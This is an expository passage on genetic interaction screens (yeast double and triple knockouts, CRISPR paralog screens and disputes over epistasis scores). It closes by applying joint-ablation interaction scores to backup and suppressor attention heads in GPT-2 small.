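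Calculating the score also requires the fitness of each single mutant, measured under the same conditions. Costanzo and colleagues crossed each strain with a partner that had a drug-resistance gene inserted at a harmless position, so that the single mutants went through the same mating, starvation and drug treatment as the double mutants. They averaged about 350 control screens for each array strain and 17 for each query strain. Most double mutants went through only one screen, with four replicate colonies, so their observed fitness is usually much less certain than their expected fitness.

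Even after these corrections, colonies grown in the same batch sometimes shared leftover patterns. Costanzo and colleagues removed 319 query strains whose scores were too similar to those of other strains in their batch.

### Deciding what counts as an interaction

Every pair gets a score, and noise alone will make most scores differ slightly from zero. Costanzo and colleagues therefore use two criteria. One is the p-value, the probability of getting a score at least this far from zero if the genes don't interact. The other is the size of ε. They suggest three cut-offs:

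- **Lenient:** *p* below 0.05.
- **Intermediate:** *p* below 0.05, and ε above 0.08 or below −0.08.
- **Stringent:** *p* below 0.05, and ε above 0.16 or below −0.12.

In a screen of this size, geneticists need both the p-value and the effect size to identify interactions. If no two yeast genes interacted, about 5% of 23 million double mutants, or 1.15 million, would still pass the lenient cut-off by chance. Effect size alone is also unreliable, because a few erratic colonies can produce a large score.

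Costanzo and colleagues treat most gene pairs that score below −0.35 as synthetic lethal, since the double mutants' colonies are visibly smaller than the single mutants' colonies. This rule misses some double mutants that die, because fitness cannot fall below 0 and so ε cannot fall below −*f*(*i*)*f*(*j*). If each single mutant grows at half the normal rate, the expected fitness of the double mutant is 0.25, and a dead one scores only −0.25.

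Repeated screens of the same pairs agree only moderately, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.75 between their scores, according to Wagih and colleagues. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018) checked one set of results and estimated a false negative rate of about 40% and a false positive rate of about 20%. Those results came from yeast that had lost three genes, but Kuzmin and colleagues consider the rates consistent with the earlier screens of pairs. A screen that misses two in five real interactions is good for mapping a cell, where one missed pair among thousands does little harm, but a negative result would be poor evidence that a particular pair does not interact.

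### The yeast map

Only about 1,000 of yeast's 6,000 genes are essential on their own under standard laboratory conditions. To find out what the others do in combination, Costanzo and colleagues made about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes. The total exceeds the 18 million possible pairs because they tested many pairs twice, once with each gene in the query strain, and used several versions of some essential genes.

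Geneticists screening pairs of yeast genes found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones. The negative interactions include about 10,000 synthetic lethal pairs in which neither gene is essential. Yeast has about 5,000 nonessential genes, which make roughly 12.5 million pairs, so about one pair in a thousand is synthetic lethal. These pairs are rare, but about 3,300 of the nonessential genes belong to at least one of them and become essential when the other gene in the pair is missing.

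Some genes have far more interactions than others. At the intermediate cut-off, the average gene had a negative interaction with about 100 others, or 2% of those tested, but the most connected tenth of genes averaged 340. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as nonessential ones. About 1,000 genes had few interactions with anything. Some of these may have no role under the conditions of the screen, but others may have too many backups for a pair test to reveal their role. Costanzo and colleagues note that duplicated genes often have more extensive backup, so finding their interactions will require triple mutants.

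Negative interactions also tend to come in blocks. If two pathways can each do the same job, breaking any one step in each should harm the cell. Two pathways with five essential steps each would give 25 synthetic lethal pairs, all with the same cause. Costanzo and colleagues found this kind of pattern between protein complexes. In 293 of 6,899 pairs of nonessential complexes, the genes of one complex had an unusual number of interactions with the genes of the other, nearly all negative. Blocks make a map easier to interpret, because a group of related hits is more convincing than an isolated hit. They could also shorten a search, since one confirmed pair suggests where to look for the rest.

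However, a negative score does not always mean that one gene backs up the other, because two unrelated weaknesses can be harder to survive together. Stronger interactions tended to join genes with closely related functions, but in Costanzo and colleagues' classification, 57% of the negative interactions between nonessential genes joined genes that did not share even a cell compartment.

### Duplicate genes and unrelated backups

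Some backups arise when a cell accidentally copies a gene. The two copies, called paralogs, may keep doing overlapping work for millions of years. Other backups involve unrelated genes that reach the same result by a different route, which biologists call distributed robustness.

Yeast has a distributed backup for its supply of certain amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The gene *ARO1* helps the cell make them, while *BAP2* and *TAT1* produce transporters that bring them in from outside. A cell can stop making these amino acids if it can still import enough, and Costanzo and colleagues found strong negative interactions between *ARO1* and both transporter genes. *ARO1* also interacted with a group of six little-known genes, which suggested that they too were involved in importing amino acids. Further experiments supported this by showing that, without some of these genes, the *BAP2*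 transporter ended up in the wrong part of the cell and cells took in less of the amino acid phenylalanine.

Biologists disagree about whether duplicate genes or alternative pathways matter more as backups. Blank, Kuepfer and Sauer (2005), in *Large-scale 13C-flux analysis reveals mechanistic principles of metabolic network robustness*, considered 367 yeast strains, each missing one gene for a chemical reaction that is active when yeast grows on glucose. Of these strains, 140 died and 227 survived. The researchers could identify what had saved most of the survivors. It was a duplicate gene in about 75% of these cases and an alternative pathway in about 25%.

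Blank and colleagues fed 37 of the strains glucose containing a heavy form of carbon, then used the pattern of heavy carbon in the cells' proteins to work out which reactions had carried it. Carbon kept flowing through the same reaction when a duplicate enzyme took over, but changed course when an alternative pathway did. After the loss of the gene *ZWF1*, for example, part of one pathway ran in reverse to supply materials the cell needed. For the other strains, they inferred the backup from a model of yeast's reactions and from whether the strain survived. The carbon measurements show which reactions the cell used after losing a gene, and studies of unlearning lack this kind of evidence.

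Schrum and Gil (2012), in *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks*, reach the opposite conclusion from earlier studies of yeast. They report that unrelated genes accounted for most of the compensation after a gene was lost, and closely related genes for only a small fraction. Both conclusions may be right, because they cover different sets of genes. Blank and colleagues examined only the metabolic reactions active on one sugar, many of which have duplicate enzymes. The yeast map covers nearly the whole genome, and an average gene's 100 negative partners can't all be copies of it.

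If backups in neural networks resembled duplicate genes, researchers could look for them by comparing what components do, as they can with GPT-2's induction heads. Distributed backups would be harder to predict, and a search limited to similar components would miss them.

### Knocking out pairs in human cells

Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million possible pairs. Human cells also can't be bred like yeast, so geneticists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A short piece of RNA called a guide leads a cutting enzyme to a chosen gene. The cell repairs the cut imperfectly, which usually breaks the gene.

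In a dual-knockout screen, researchers build thousands of DNA constructs, each encoding guides for two genes, and use viruses to deliver them to a large population of cells. The cells then grow together for about two weeks. If losing both genes in a pair slows growth, the constructs that target that pair become rarer, and the researchers measure this drop by sequencing.

Most of these screens concentrate on duplicate genes, because single-gene screens seem to miss them. In *Multiplex enCas12a screens detect functional buffering among paralogs*, Dede, McLaughlin and colleagues (2020) looked at 7,282 genes that are active in nearly all cancer cell lines (cancer cells that grow indefinitely in the laboratory). Of these genes, 3,032 had never proved essential in hundreds of single-gene screens. About 28% of this group had a duplicate with at least 35% sequence similarity, compared with 12% of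 commonly essential genes. *Efficient gene knockout and genetic interaction screening* points out that single-gene screens failed even to identify the proteins MEK and ERK as critical to cancer cells, although cancer drugs work by blocking them. The drugs block several related proteins at once, while a single knockout leaves the duplicates working.

Dede and colleagues tested 405 gene pairs, nearly all of them duplicates, in lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer cells. They used three guides for each gene in case one failed, and tried all nine combinations in both orders, which made 18 constructs per pair. As single-gene controls, they combined each gene's guides with guides for genes that cells don't need. These control cells also had two cuts in their DNA, so any harm from the cutting would affect the single and double knockouts alike.

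They measured the change in each construct's abundance on a logarithmic scale and predicted the effect of a double knockout by adding the effects of the two single knockouts. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so this is equivalent to the multiplication rule used in yeast. They then compared each pair's deviation from the prediction with those of the other pairs, and counted the pair as a hit if its deviation was more than three standard deviations below the average.

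By this standard, 24 pairs were hits in at least one cell type, 19 in at least two and 14 in all three. In a separate test of the cutting on two surface proteins, about 80% of cells lost both, so some cells in the screen probably kept a working copy of a gene the researchers meant to remove.

One of the hits was the pair *CNOT7* and *CNOT8*, which produce interchangeable parts of a complex that controls the activity of other genes. *A next-generation dual guide CRISPR system for genetic interaction library screening* tested the same pair outside a pooled screen. Losing either gene alone had little or no effect on growth, but losing both slowed it substantially. The researchers confirmed that the proteins had disappeared, so failed cutting can't explain why the single knockouts looked harmless.

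Larger screens have also found that most duplicates do not form synthetic lethal pairs. *Combinatorial CRISPR screen identifies fitness effects of gene paralogues* reports 105 hits among 1,191 pairs, only 27 of which affected more than one cell line. A more recent paper, *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans*, tested 678 duplicate pairs in colon cancer cells and in nearly normal blood cells. It found negative interactions in 42 pairs, or 6.2%, close to the 5.9% that Dede and colleagues found.

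These hit rates are dozens of times higher than the rate of synthetic lethality among all pairs of nonessential yeast genes. The species and cut-offs differ, but choosing likely candidates clearly saves a lot of work. Comparing genes across species can help identify those candidates. *The synthetic lethal interaction between CDS1 and CDS2 is a vulnerability* selected human duplicates that have only one counterpart in a fruit fly or a small worm, where losing that counterpart is fatal. A human cell probably needs at least one of the two duplicates if the animal dies without its single copy.

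Other shortcuts have been less reliable. In *Paralog buffering contributes to the variable essentiality of genes*, De Kegel and Ryan recommended looking at duplicates that arose when an ancestor's whole genome doubled and that produce parts of known protein complexes. In Dede and colleagues' screen, duplicates from such a doubling made up 62.5% of the hits but also 60.7% of the pairs tested, so origin alone did not help. That comparison did not test the two criteria together.

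Laboratories often disagree about which pairs interact. *Z-scores outperform similar methods for analyzing CRISPR paralog synthetic lethality screens* compared several screens and concluded that even good ones can reasonably be expected to overlap by about 50%. *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss* cites four groups that have reported the pair *CREBBP* and *EP300* as synthetic lethal, but only one that has reported *RAB1A* and *RAB1B*. Some of the disagreement comes from experimental error and some from real differences between cells.

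### Hits depend on what the cell needs

A backup pair can be synthetic lethal only if the cell needs what the pair does. Dede and colleagues tested two well-known pairs from a complex that helps control access to DNA, *ARID1A* with *ARID1B* and *SMARCA2* with *SMARCA4*, and found no interaction, probably because their three types of cell could live without the whole complex. Another pair, *CCNE1* and *CCNE2*, interacted most clearly in the ovarian cancer cells, which depended heavily on the protein that both genes help activate.

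Growth conditions have the same effect in yeast. Blank and colleagues calculated that 339 of 745 known metabolic reactions were active when yeast grew on glucose. Losing a gene for an idle reaction did no harm because the cell was not using that reaction, rather than because a backup took over. They also measured the growth of 38 single-gene mutants in two media. In a rich medium, only three grew at least 20% more slowly than normal yeast, but a much larger share had significant defects when glucose was the only source of carbon.

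Very few genes are dispensable in every environment. Schrum and Gil describe experiments in which deleting a single yeast gene had no effect on survival or growth in several environments for about 80% of the genes. When researchers tried a much wider range of chemicals and stresses, nearly every gene mattered in at least one. Costanzo and colleagues made their map using one type of yeast in one set of conditions, and they expect other conditions to reveal new interactions, especially for the 1,000 or so genes that seemed to have few.

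Conditions can also change how many genes must be removed to stop growth. Yeast without *ARO1* can't make certain amino acids, so it can survive only by importing them from its food. Removing *ARO1* alone should therefore stop growth when the food lacks those amino acids, but when the food contains them, the yeast must also lose the ability to import them.

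## What happens when three or more genes are removed

If a yeast cell can survive with any one of three genes, a complete map of single and double knockouts will show nothing unusual about those genes. The cell will die only if it loses all three. Yeast's 6,000 genes form about 36 billion triples, 2,000 times the number of pairs, and geneticists have tested only a tiny sample of the triples.

### A score for three genes

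A triple mutant may grow badly just because two of its missing genes back each other up. To find out whether the third loss adds anything, geneticists subtract what the single and pair losses already predict. Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues derive the score in *Supplementary Materials for Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions* (2018). If the three genes are unrelated, the expected fitness is *f*(*i*)*f*(*j*)*f*(*k*). If *i* and *j* interact but *k* is unrelated to both, the expected fitness is *f*(*ij*)*f*(*k*), which equals *f*(*i*)*f*(*j*)*f*(*k*) + ε(*ij*)*f*(*k*). Each interacting pair therefore adds its own score ε, scaled by the fitness of the third mutant. Allowing for all three pairs gives

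τ = *f*(*ijk*) − *f*(*i*)*f*(*j*)*f*(*k*) − ε(*ij*)*f*(*k*) − ε(*ik*)*f*(*j*) − ε(*jk*)*f*(*i*)

Two invented cases show what the subtraction does:

| Genes | Single mutants | Double mutants | Triple mutant | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backup pair and an unrelated gene | all 1.00 | 0.10, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Three genes that back each other up | all 1.00 | all 0.98 | 0.20 | −0.74 |

In the first case the triple mutant is nearly dead, but the pair accounts for all the damage. In the second case each pair has an ε of −0.02, far too small to count as an interaction. Together, the three pairs predict a fitness of 0.94 for the triple mutant, but its actual fitness is 0.74 lower.

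### Nearly 200,000 triple mutants

Kuzmin and colleagues adapted the robotic crosses that geneticists use to remove pairs of genes. They crossed query strains that lacked two genes, instead of the usual one, with an array of strains that each lacked one other gene.

Kuzmin and colleagues chose 151 query pairs to cover a range of three properties from the existing map of pairs: how strongly the two genes interacted with each other, how many other genes they interacted with on average, and how similar their interaction profiles were. A gene's profile is the list of its scores with all the other genes, and genes that do related jobs tend to have similar profiles. Dividing each property into three levels gave 27 combinations, with an average of 5.6 query pairs in each, though the pairs were unevenly spread. They mostly avoided duplicated genes, which are too few to account for much of the whole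 network. They added 31 query pairs from outside these limits for checks and comparisons.

The array had 1,182 strains covering about 20% of yeast's genes. Of these, 990 lacked a nonessential gene and 192 had a weakened essential gene. An algorithm picked the strains whose interactions best reproduced the groups of related genes on the full map, so the array was representative of the genome.

The score also requires the fitness of the double mutants. For every query strain lacking genes *i* and *j*, Kuzmin and colleagues therefore screened two control strains, one lacking only *i* and the other only *j*, against the same array in the same batch. They ran everything twice, for a total of 1,092 screens.

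These screens measured 195,666 triple mutants, or about one in every 180,000 possible triples. Kuzmin and colleagues looked only for negative interactions, which they can measure more accurately than positive ones. They found 3,196 with τ below −0.08 and *p* below 0.05, or 1.6% of the triples tested. In the controls, 2.3% of the pairs had negative interactions. The triple interactions were also about 25% weaker on average than the pair interactions.

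### How many of the hits are real

The error rates quoted earlier for this screen, about 40% false negatives and 20% false positives, come from a single query strain, which lacked *CLN1* and *CLN2*, two genes that help start cell division. An earlier study had found genes that this strain could not do without, and Kuzmin and colleagues confirmed 15 of them by hand. Their screen had detected 9 of the 15. With so few cases, a standard 95% interval for the share missed runs from about 20% to 64%.

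To estimate false positives, the researchers retested 34 of the strain's hits and confirmed 26. Of the other eight, seven were inconclusive and one clearly failed. The "false positive rate" here means the share of reported hits that may be wrong, not the share of harmless triples that the screen wrongly reports, which must be far lower.

A second, lower estimate, based on how well repeated screens agreed, suggests that only about half of the reported triple interactions are real. The two estimates may differ because the *CLN1*–*CLN2* strain had 73 hits, while the average query strain had about 18. A hit is more likely to be real in a strain with many real interactions.

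Triple screens have a source of error that pair screens don't. If the controls miss an interaction between two genes, its effect remains in the triple mutant's score and looks like a triple interaction, so a reliable triple screen needs an even more reliable pair screen. Kuzmin and colleagues calculated that with a single run of each screen, about 50% of the reported pair interactions would be real, but only 28% of the triple interactions. Running everything twice raised these figures to 80% for pairs and about 50% for triples.

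### Triples that pair tests do not predict

Searching for triples by adding a third gene to pairs that interact takes less work than testing all triples, but it would have missed about a third of the classified triple interactions in yeast. Of the 3,196 triple interactions, 1,859 included at least one pair that interacted by itself, and 1,024 included none. The remaining 313 could not be classified because the query strain's own fitness measurement was unreliable.

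Someone searching for backups would probably follow only negative pairs, since a positive score suggests that two genes work in the same pathway. They would then also miss 243 triples whose only interacting pairs were positive, bringing the total missed to 1,267 of 2,883, or 44%.

These shares are rough. Some of the 1,024 may contain a pair interaction that the controls missed, which would make the share counted as new too high. But the choice of query pairs probably made it too low. Whenever the two query genes interact, every triple built on them counts as overlapping a known pair. About half of the 151 query pairs had a score below −0.08 on the earlier map, compared with under 4% of all gene pairs, so a random sample of triples would include far fewer of these overlaps.

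Pair data still helped in choosing which pairs to test for triple interactions. Query pairs tended to have more triple interactions if their two genes had similar profiles (a correlation of 0.41) or interacted strongly with each other (0.23), and so did query strains that grew poorly. The average fitness of the two single mutants was almost uncorrelated with the number of triple interactions (−0.03). About 22% of the query strains accounted for half of all the triple interactions.

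The query pair *MDY2* and *MTC1* had among the most triple interactions. Separately, these genes interacted mostly with others involved in cell shape and in the early stages of moving proteins through the cell. The double mutant also interacted with genes involved in copying and repairing DNA. Kuzmin and colleagues then treated the strains with hydroxyurea, a drug that interferes with DNA copying, and the double mutant was markedly more sensitive. They suspect an indirect cause, in which faulty transport disturbs signals or nutrients that DNA copying depends on. Triple interactions generally linked genes with less closely related functions than pair interactions did.

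### A hundred times as many interactions

Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that yeast has on the order of 100 times as many negative triple interactions as negative pair interactions. They reached this figure in four steps:

1. For each of the 27 combinations of properties, calculate the average number of triple interactions per query pair.
2. Multiply by 5,794/1,182, to scale up from the array to nearly the whole genome.
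3. Multiply by the number of gene pairs in the genome with that combination of properties, and add up the results.
4. Divide by three, because a triple contains three pairs and the sum counts it once for each.

The estimate was about 90 million triple interactions, compared with roughly 630,000 pair interactions. It covers only the quarter of all triples that resemble the ones tested. A less certain estimate for the whole genome is 324 million, about 500 times the number of pairs. The pair figure includes a correction for missed and false hits, but the triple figures are scaled up from the raw results.

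By these estimates, about 3.6% of gene pairs interact negatively, compared with only about 1% of triples. Triple interactions are still more numerous because there are 2,000 times as many triples as pairs. This makes them harder to search for, since there are more interactions to find and each test is less likely to find one.

Most of these interactions slow growth rather than kill the cell, so their importance depends on how much slowing counts as harmful. Kuzmin and colleagues estimated how many genes a yeast cell must keep to avoid losing both genes in any harmful pair. They counted 1,128 genes as essential on their own. The cell needs 1,414 genes if every double mutant must keep at least 10% of normal fitness, and 4,183, or about 70% of the genome, if the threshold is 90%. They expect that also counting triples would bring the number close to the full set of genes.

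### The dispute over the score

Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, argue that τ is the wrong measure. They call it chimeric because it assumes that unrelated effects multiply but then measures departures from that rule by subtraction. Their alternative uses multiplication and division throughout:

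*M* = *f*(*ijk*)*f*(*i*)*f*(*j*)*f*(*k*) / [*f*(*ij*)*f*(*ik*)*f*(*jk*)]

An *M* of 1 means no triple interaction, and an *M* below 1 means a negative interaction. For pairs, the corresponding choice is between ε and the ratio *f*(*ij*)/[*f*(*i*)*f*(*j*)]. These two measures always agree on whether an interaction is positive or negative, which may be why few geneticists noticed the problem. For triples, the corresponding measures can disagree, as these invented cases show. Each single mutant in them has a fitness of 1.

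| Each double mutant | Triple mutant | τ | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.20 | −0.74 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | +0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | +0.55 | 0.40 |

In the last two rows, each pair has an ε of −0.5. Adding these up predicts a fitness of −0.5 for the triple mutant, which is impossible because fitness cannot be negative. Even a dead triple mutant, with a fitness of 0, would have a τ of +0.5. So τ cannot detect a negative triple interaction among genes whose pairs already interact this strongly.

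Chitra and colleagues rescored 7,957 triples from a later yeast screen by the same group, using cut-offs for *M* that matched the usual ones for τ. About 12% of the triples changed category. Nearly all of these moved between "interaction" and "too small to count", and only ten changed from positive to negative. The multiplicative formula added 476 negative interactions and dropped 91, so the total rose from 1,618 to 2,003. In the 2018 data it added 746 and dropped 177.

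The added interactions look real, because their genes were more likely than chance to be active at the same times, to make proteins that bind each other and to have related functions. The 91 dropped triples showed no significant tendency of this kind, although a group that small gives a weak test. One added triple, *NUP53*, *ASM4* and *NUP145*, has a τ of +0.25 but an *M* of 0.68. All three genes make parts of the pore that lets molecules into and out of the cell's nucleus.

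Chitra and colleagues also ran simulations in which *M* recovered the true interactions better than τ did. These simulations are less persuasive because their data came from a multiplicative model, the model that *M* assumes. *M* also has a weakness, because it divides by the fitness of the double mutants. For the triple *CIK1*, *VIK1* and *SUP35*, τ is −0.03 and *M* is 75. One of the double mutants had less than a hundredth of the triple mutant's fitness, so a tiny error in measuring it would change *M* enormously. Earlier experiments support a positive interaction among these genes, but hardly one that large.

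The two formulas disagree more often as more genes are involved. When Chitra and colleagues drew fitness values at random between 0 and 1, the formulas disagreed on the sign of 28% of three-way interactions, 43% of four-way ones and 48% of five-way ones. Real fitness values are less scattered, so these figures overstate how often the formulas disagree in practice. The choice of formula matters least for well-hidden backups, because both scores are strongly negative when every single and double mutant grows almost normally but the triple mutant dies.

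### Five genes behind a rough colony

Geneticists have found interactions among more than three genes, mostly by starting from one trait or one family of genes. In *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait in Yeast*, Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014) crossed a laboratory strain with a strain from a patient. Both parents formed smooth colonies, but about 2% of 250 offspring formed rough ones. If the trait needed a particular version of each of five genes, and offspring inherited each version half the time, about 3% (one in 32) should have been rough.

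To find the genes, Taylor and Ehrenreich mated a rough offspring with each of the original parents. This raised the share of rough colonies to 12.5% in one cross and 21.2% in the other, because fewer of the relevant genes now varied. They sequenced 180 rough offspring from these crosses and found five regions of the genome that nearly all of them shared. Further crosses narrowed the regions to 22 genes. They deleted 20 of these one at a time from a rough strain and tested the other two, which are essential genes, in another way. In each region, only one of the deletions made the colonies smooth.

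This is a five-gene interaction, but removing any one of the genes would abolish the trait, because all five have to be present in the right version, as in an AND gate with five inputs. The number of parts in an interaction (its order) can therefore be very different from the number that must be removed.

The same trait also had a partial backup. A few rough colonies carried the "wrong" version of *END3*, one of the five genes. In these colonies, the laboratory strain's versions of two other regions apparently compensated for it together. Deleting *END3* completely still made the colonies smooth, so the two regions could compensate for the wrong version of the gene but not for its absence.

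### Sixteen pumps and sixteen drugs

Yeast has 16 related transporter genes linked to resistance against several drugs, and many of the proteins they make pump drugs out of the cell. Each gene can be kept or deleted, which gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations. Celaj, Gebbia and colleagues (2019) sampled about 8% of them in *Highly Combinatorial Genetic Interaction Analysis Reveals a Multi-Drug Transporter Influence Network*. They crossed a strain that lacked all 16 genes with a normal one, so that each offspring lost a random subset. Because each strain carried a DNA barcode, they could grow thousands together in a drug and count the survivors by sequencing. They measured 5,353 strains in 16 drugs.

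This design can reveal what a gene does even if the gene has two perfect backups. Each backup was missing from about half of the strains, so both were missing from about a quarter, and the gene's effect would show up in those strains.

Celaj and colleagues found interactions among three or more genes for 14 of the 16 drugs, and 11 of the 16 genes took part in at least one five-gene interaction. The tests for which genes each strain had lost were only about 93 to 94% accurate per gene, so many strains probably had at least one wrong label. But when the researchers individually built all 32 combinations of deletions for five of the genes, the strains' resistance to the antifungal drug fluconazole closely matched the pooled results, with a correlation of 0.95.

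The number of genes that mattered depended on the drug:

- **Beauvericin:** Deleting *YOR1* alone made cells sensitive, and the researchers found no interactions.
- **Mitoxantrone:** Four genes, *SNQ2*, *PDR5*, *YOR1* and *YBT1*, seem to pump out the drug in parallel. Deleting the weaker two, *YOR1* and *YBT1*, had no significant effect. Deleting *SNQ2* and *PDR5* lowered resistance by 7%. Losing all four did more harm than the losses of any three would predict.
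- **Fluconazole:** Deleting *SNQ2*, *YBT1*, *YCF1* and *YOR1* together made cells more resistant. Also deleting *PDR5* made them about as sensitive as cells that had lost only *PDR5*.

The fluconazole result resembles self-repair that overshoots. *PDR5* makes the main pump for this drug, and the other four transporters normally limit its production. With all four gone, the cells made 2.1 times as much of the RNA that encodes the pump. Someone trying to reduce fluconazole resistance could therefore increase it by deleting those four genes first.

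### Twenty-one sugar transporters

Abolishing a function can take many more than four or five removals. In *Exploiting the pathway structure of metabolism to reveal high-order epistasis*, Imielinski and Belta (2008) used a computer model of metabolism in the gut bacterium *E. coli* to find more than 11,000 minimal sets of reactions whose joint removal would stop growth. A large majority of the sets contained five or more reactions. These results are calculations, but yeast's sugar transporters show that living cells can also have this much redundancy.

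Yeast takes in glucose through a large family of transporters. *Transcription of hexose transporters of Saccharomyces cerevisiae is affected by change in oxygen provision* describes two laboratory strains that differ in how many of these they can lose. One can't grow on glucose after losing seven transporter genes, *HXT1* to *HXT7*. The other stops growing on glucose only after losing all 17 *HXT* genes and *GAL2*. In that second strain, making the cells overproduce almost any one of the 18 transporters restored growth on at least one sugar. Eighteen is an upper limit on how many genes must be removed, because *HXT12* does not seem to transport sugar.

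In a study summarised in the Saccharomyces Genome Database, researchers deleted 21 transporter genes, and the yeast completely stopped taking in glucose. When they then deleted a 22nd gene, *SNF3*, which makes a glucose sensor rather than a transporter, the yeast regained some growth on sugar. The cells must have had other proteins that could carry sugar, which had contributed nothing measurable while the sensor was in place.

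## What joint ablations have found in neural networks

Researchers who ablate parts of neural networks can score interactions much as geneticists do, except that they usually measure damage instead of growth and add the individual effects instead of multiplying them.

Let *D*(*T*) be the damage from ablating a set of components *T*, such as the number of logits by which the right answer's lead shrinks. For two components, the interaction is

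*I*(*ab*) = *D*(*ab*) − *D*(*a*) − *D*(*b*)

This is the change in the effect of *b* once *a* is gone. For three components, it is

*I*(*abc*) = *D*(*abc*) − *D*(*ab*) − *D*(*ac*) − *D*(*bc*) + *D*(*a*) + *D*(*b*) + *D*(*c*)

which is the change in the interaction of *a* and *b* once *c* is gone. The general rule, which mathematicians call inclusion and exclusion or the Möbius transform, is

*I*(*T*) = Σ (−1)ⁿ *D*(*A*)

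where the sum runs over every subset *A* of *T*, and *n* is the number of components in *T* that *A* leaves out. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses this rule to split the damage from any joint ablation exactly into the interactions of all the sets inside it, counting a single component's damage as its own interaction. The split makes no assumption about how the network works.

A positive *I* means the joint ablation did more damage than expected from the smaller ones, which is what backups cause. In yeast, the same situation gives a negative ε, because fitness falls as damage rises.

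Adding damage makes sense in logits because the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. Adding damage in logits therefore multiplies odds, just as the geneticists' rule multiplies fitness effects. For three components, *I* equals minus the logarithm of the *M* that Chitra and colleagues recommend, with odds in place of fitness. Measuring in logits avoids the mixture of multiplication and subtraction that they criticise in τ.

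These invented cases show how the scores behave when the full ability counts as 1:

| Arrangement | Damage from one | Damage from two | Damage from all three | Pair interactions | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| All three are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| *A* then *B*, or *C* alone | 0 | *AB* 0, *AC* 1, *BC* 1 | 1 | *AB* 0, *AC* +1, *BC* +1 | −1 |

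The sign of an interaction distinguishes backups from parts in series for pairs but not for triples, since three perfect backups and three essential steps both score +1. A three-way interaction can be interpreted only alongside the pair interactions, because it also corrects for any overcounting in them.

### Backups in the name circuit

The clearest measurements come from GPT-2 small's name circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* set the outputs of the three name mover heads and the eight known backup heads to zero on four batches of 96 sentences.

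| Heads ablated | Sum of single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of the single ablations, while random sets of the same size were roughly additive. The right name still led by 1.27 logits on average, down from 2.57 in the intact model. That is a drop of 1.30 logits, compared with 0.28 and 0.30 when the two groups were ablated separately, so the interaction between the groups is 0.72 logits.

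The published figures also show that pair interactions cannot explain all of this. Ablating one backup causes an average drop of 0.046 logits in the intact model and 0.102 after all three name movers are ablated. Over eight backups, this increase totals 0.45 logits. The remaining 0.27 must come from interactions that involve at least two backups and at least one name mover. A search that ablates the name movers and then the backups one at a time, restoring each before the next, cannot detect that part.

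Pair interactions were still enough to find most of the backups. A score using only each head's pair interactions with the name movers ranked the known backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.941 for the score that includes interactions of every order.

The eight backup heads contribute very unequally. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each one's interaction with the three name movers as a group, replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from other prompts. The interactions add up to 1.06 logits, and 0.60 of that comes from one head, which favours the wrong name in the intact model and the right name once the name movers are ablated.

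### A suppressor can look like a backup

In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) repeated the group ablations and added the two negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit. The test used 128 pairs of names in four sentence frames, with the names in either order.

| Groups | Interaction with mean ablation | Interaction with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups | 1.08 | 1.27 |
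| Name movers and negative heads | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| Backups and negative heads | about 0.5 | 0.52 |
| All three groups (three-way) | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The largest interaction is between the name movers and the negative heads, not the backups. With mean ablation, removing the name movers lowered the right name's lead by 0.30 logits, and removing the negative heads raised it by 2.27. If these effects were independent, removing both groups would raise the lead by 1.97. It rose by only 0.14, because the negative heads have little to suppress once the name movers are off.

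A positive interaction is therefore not enough to identify a backup. Single ablations help distinguish backups from suppressors, since removing a suppressor improves the score and removing a backup usually doesn't. Suppression also hides how much the name movers matter. Removing them lowers the score by 2.13 logits when the negative heads are already off, compared with 0.30 when those heads are on.

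Ablating the negative heads strengthens the interaction between the name movers and backups, from 1.08 to 1.40 logits with mean ablation and from 1.27 to 1.87 with zero ablation. Testing the groups only in pairs would miss this three-way interaction.

The exact sizes of the interactions are less reliable than their signs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* and Erramilli both zeroed the same eleven heads in the same model, but the interaction between name movers and backups was 0.72 logits in one study and 1.27 in the other. The studies used different sentences, which may explain the difference.

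### Parts in series

When one component feeds another, ablating the first removes some of the second's input, so the second's effect moves towards zero. If the second component helps with the task, the interaction is negative.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs, each consisting of an S-inhibition head and one of the earlier heads that supply it with information. In every pair, ablating both heads reduced performance by less than the sum of the reductions from ablating each one alone. In the strongest pair, ablating the earlier head alone reduced performance by 1.08 logits, ablating the S-inhibition head alone reduced it by 1.21, and ablating both reduced it by 1.79, compared with a sum of 2.30.

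If the second component hurts task performance, the same dependence gives a positive interaction. The negative name movers rely on the S-inhibition heads, and all eight pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head had positive interactions, the largest being 0.63. Someone looking only at the sign would mistake these pairs for backups, although they are in series.

MLP layers can show both relationships at once. GPT-2 small can complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated pairs of the model's first four MLP layers on 1,000 such prompts and measured how much higher the average logit was for later years than for the others.

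| MLP layers | Interaction |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.29 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.39 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.36 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.22 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.04 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.13 |

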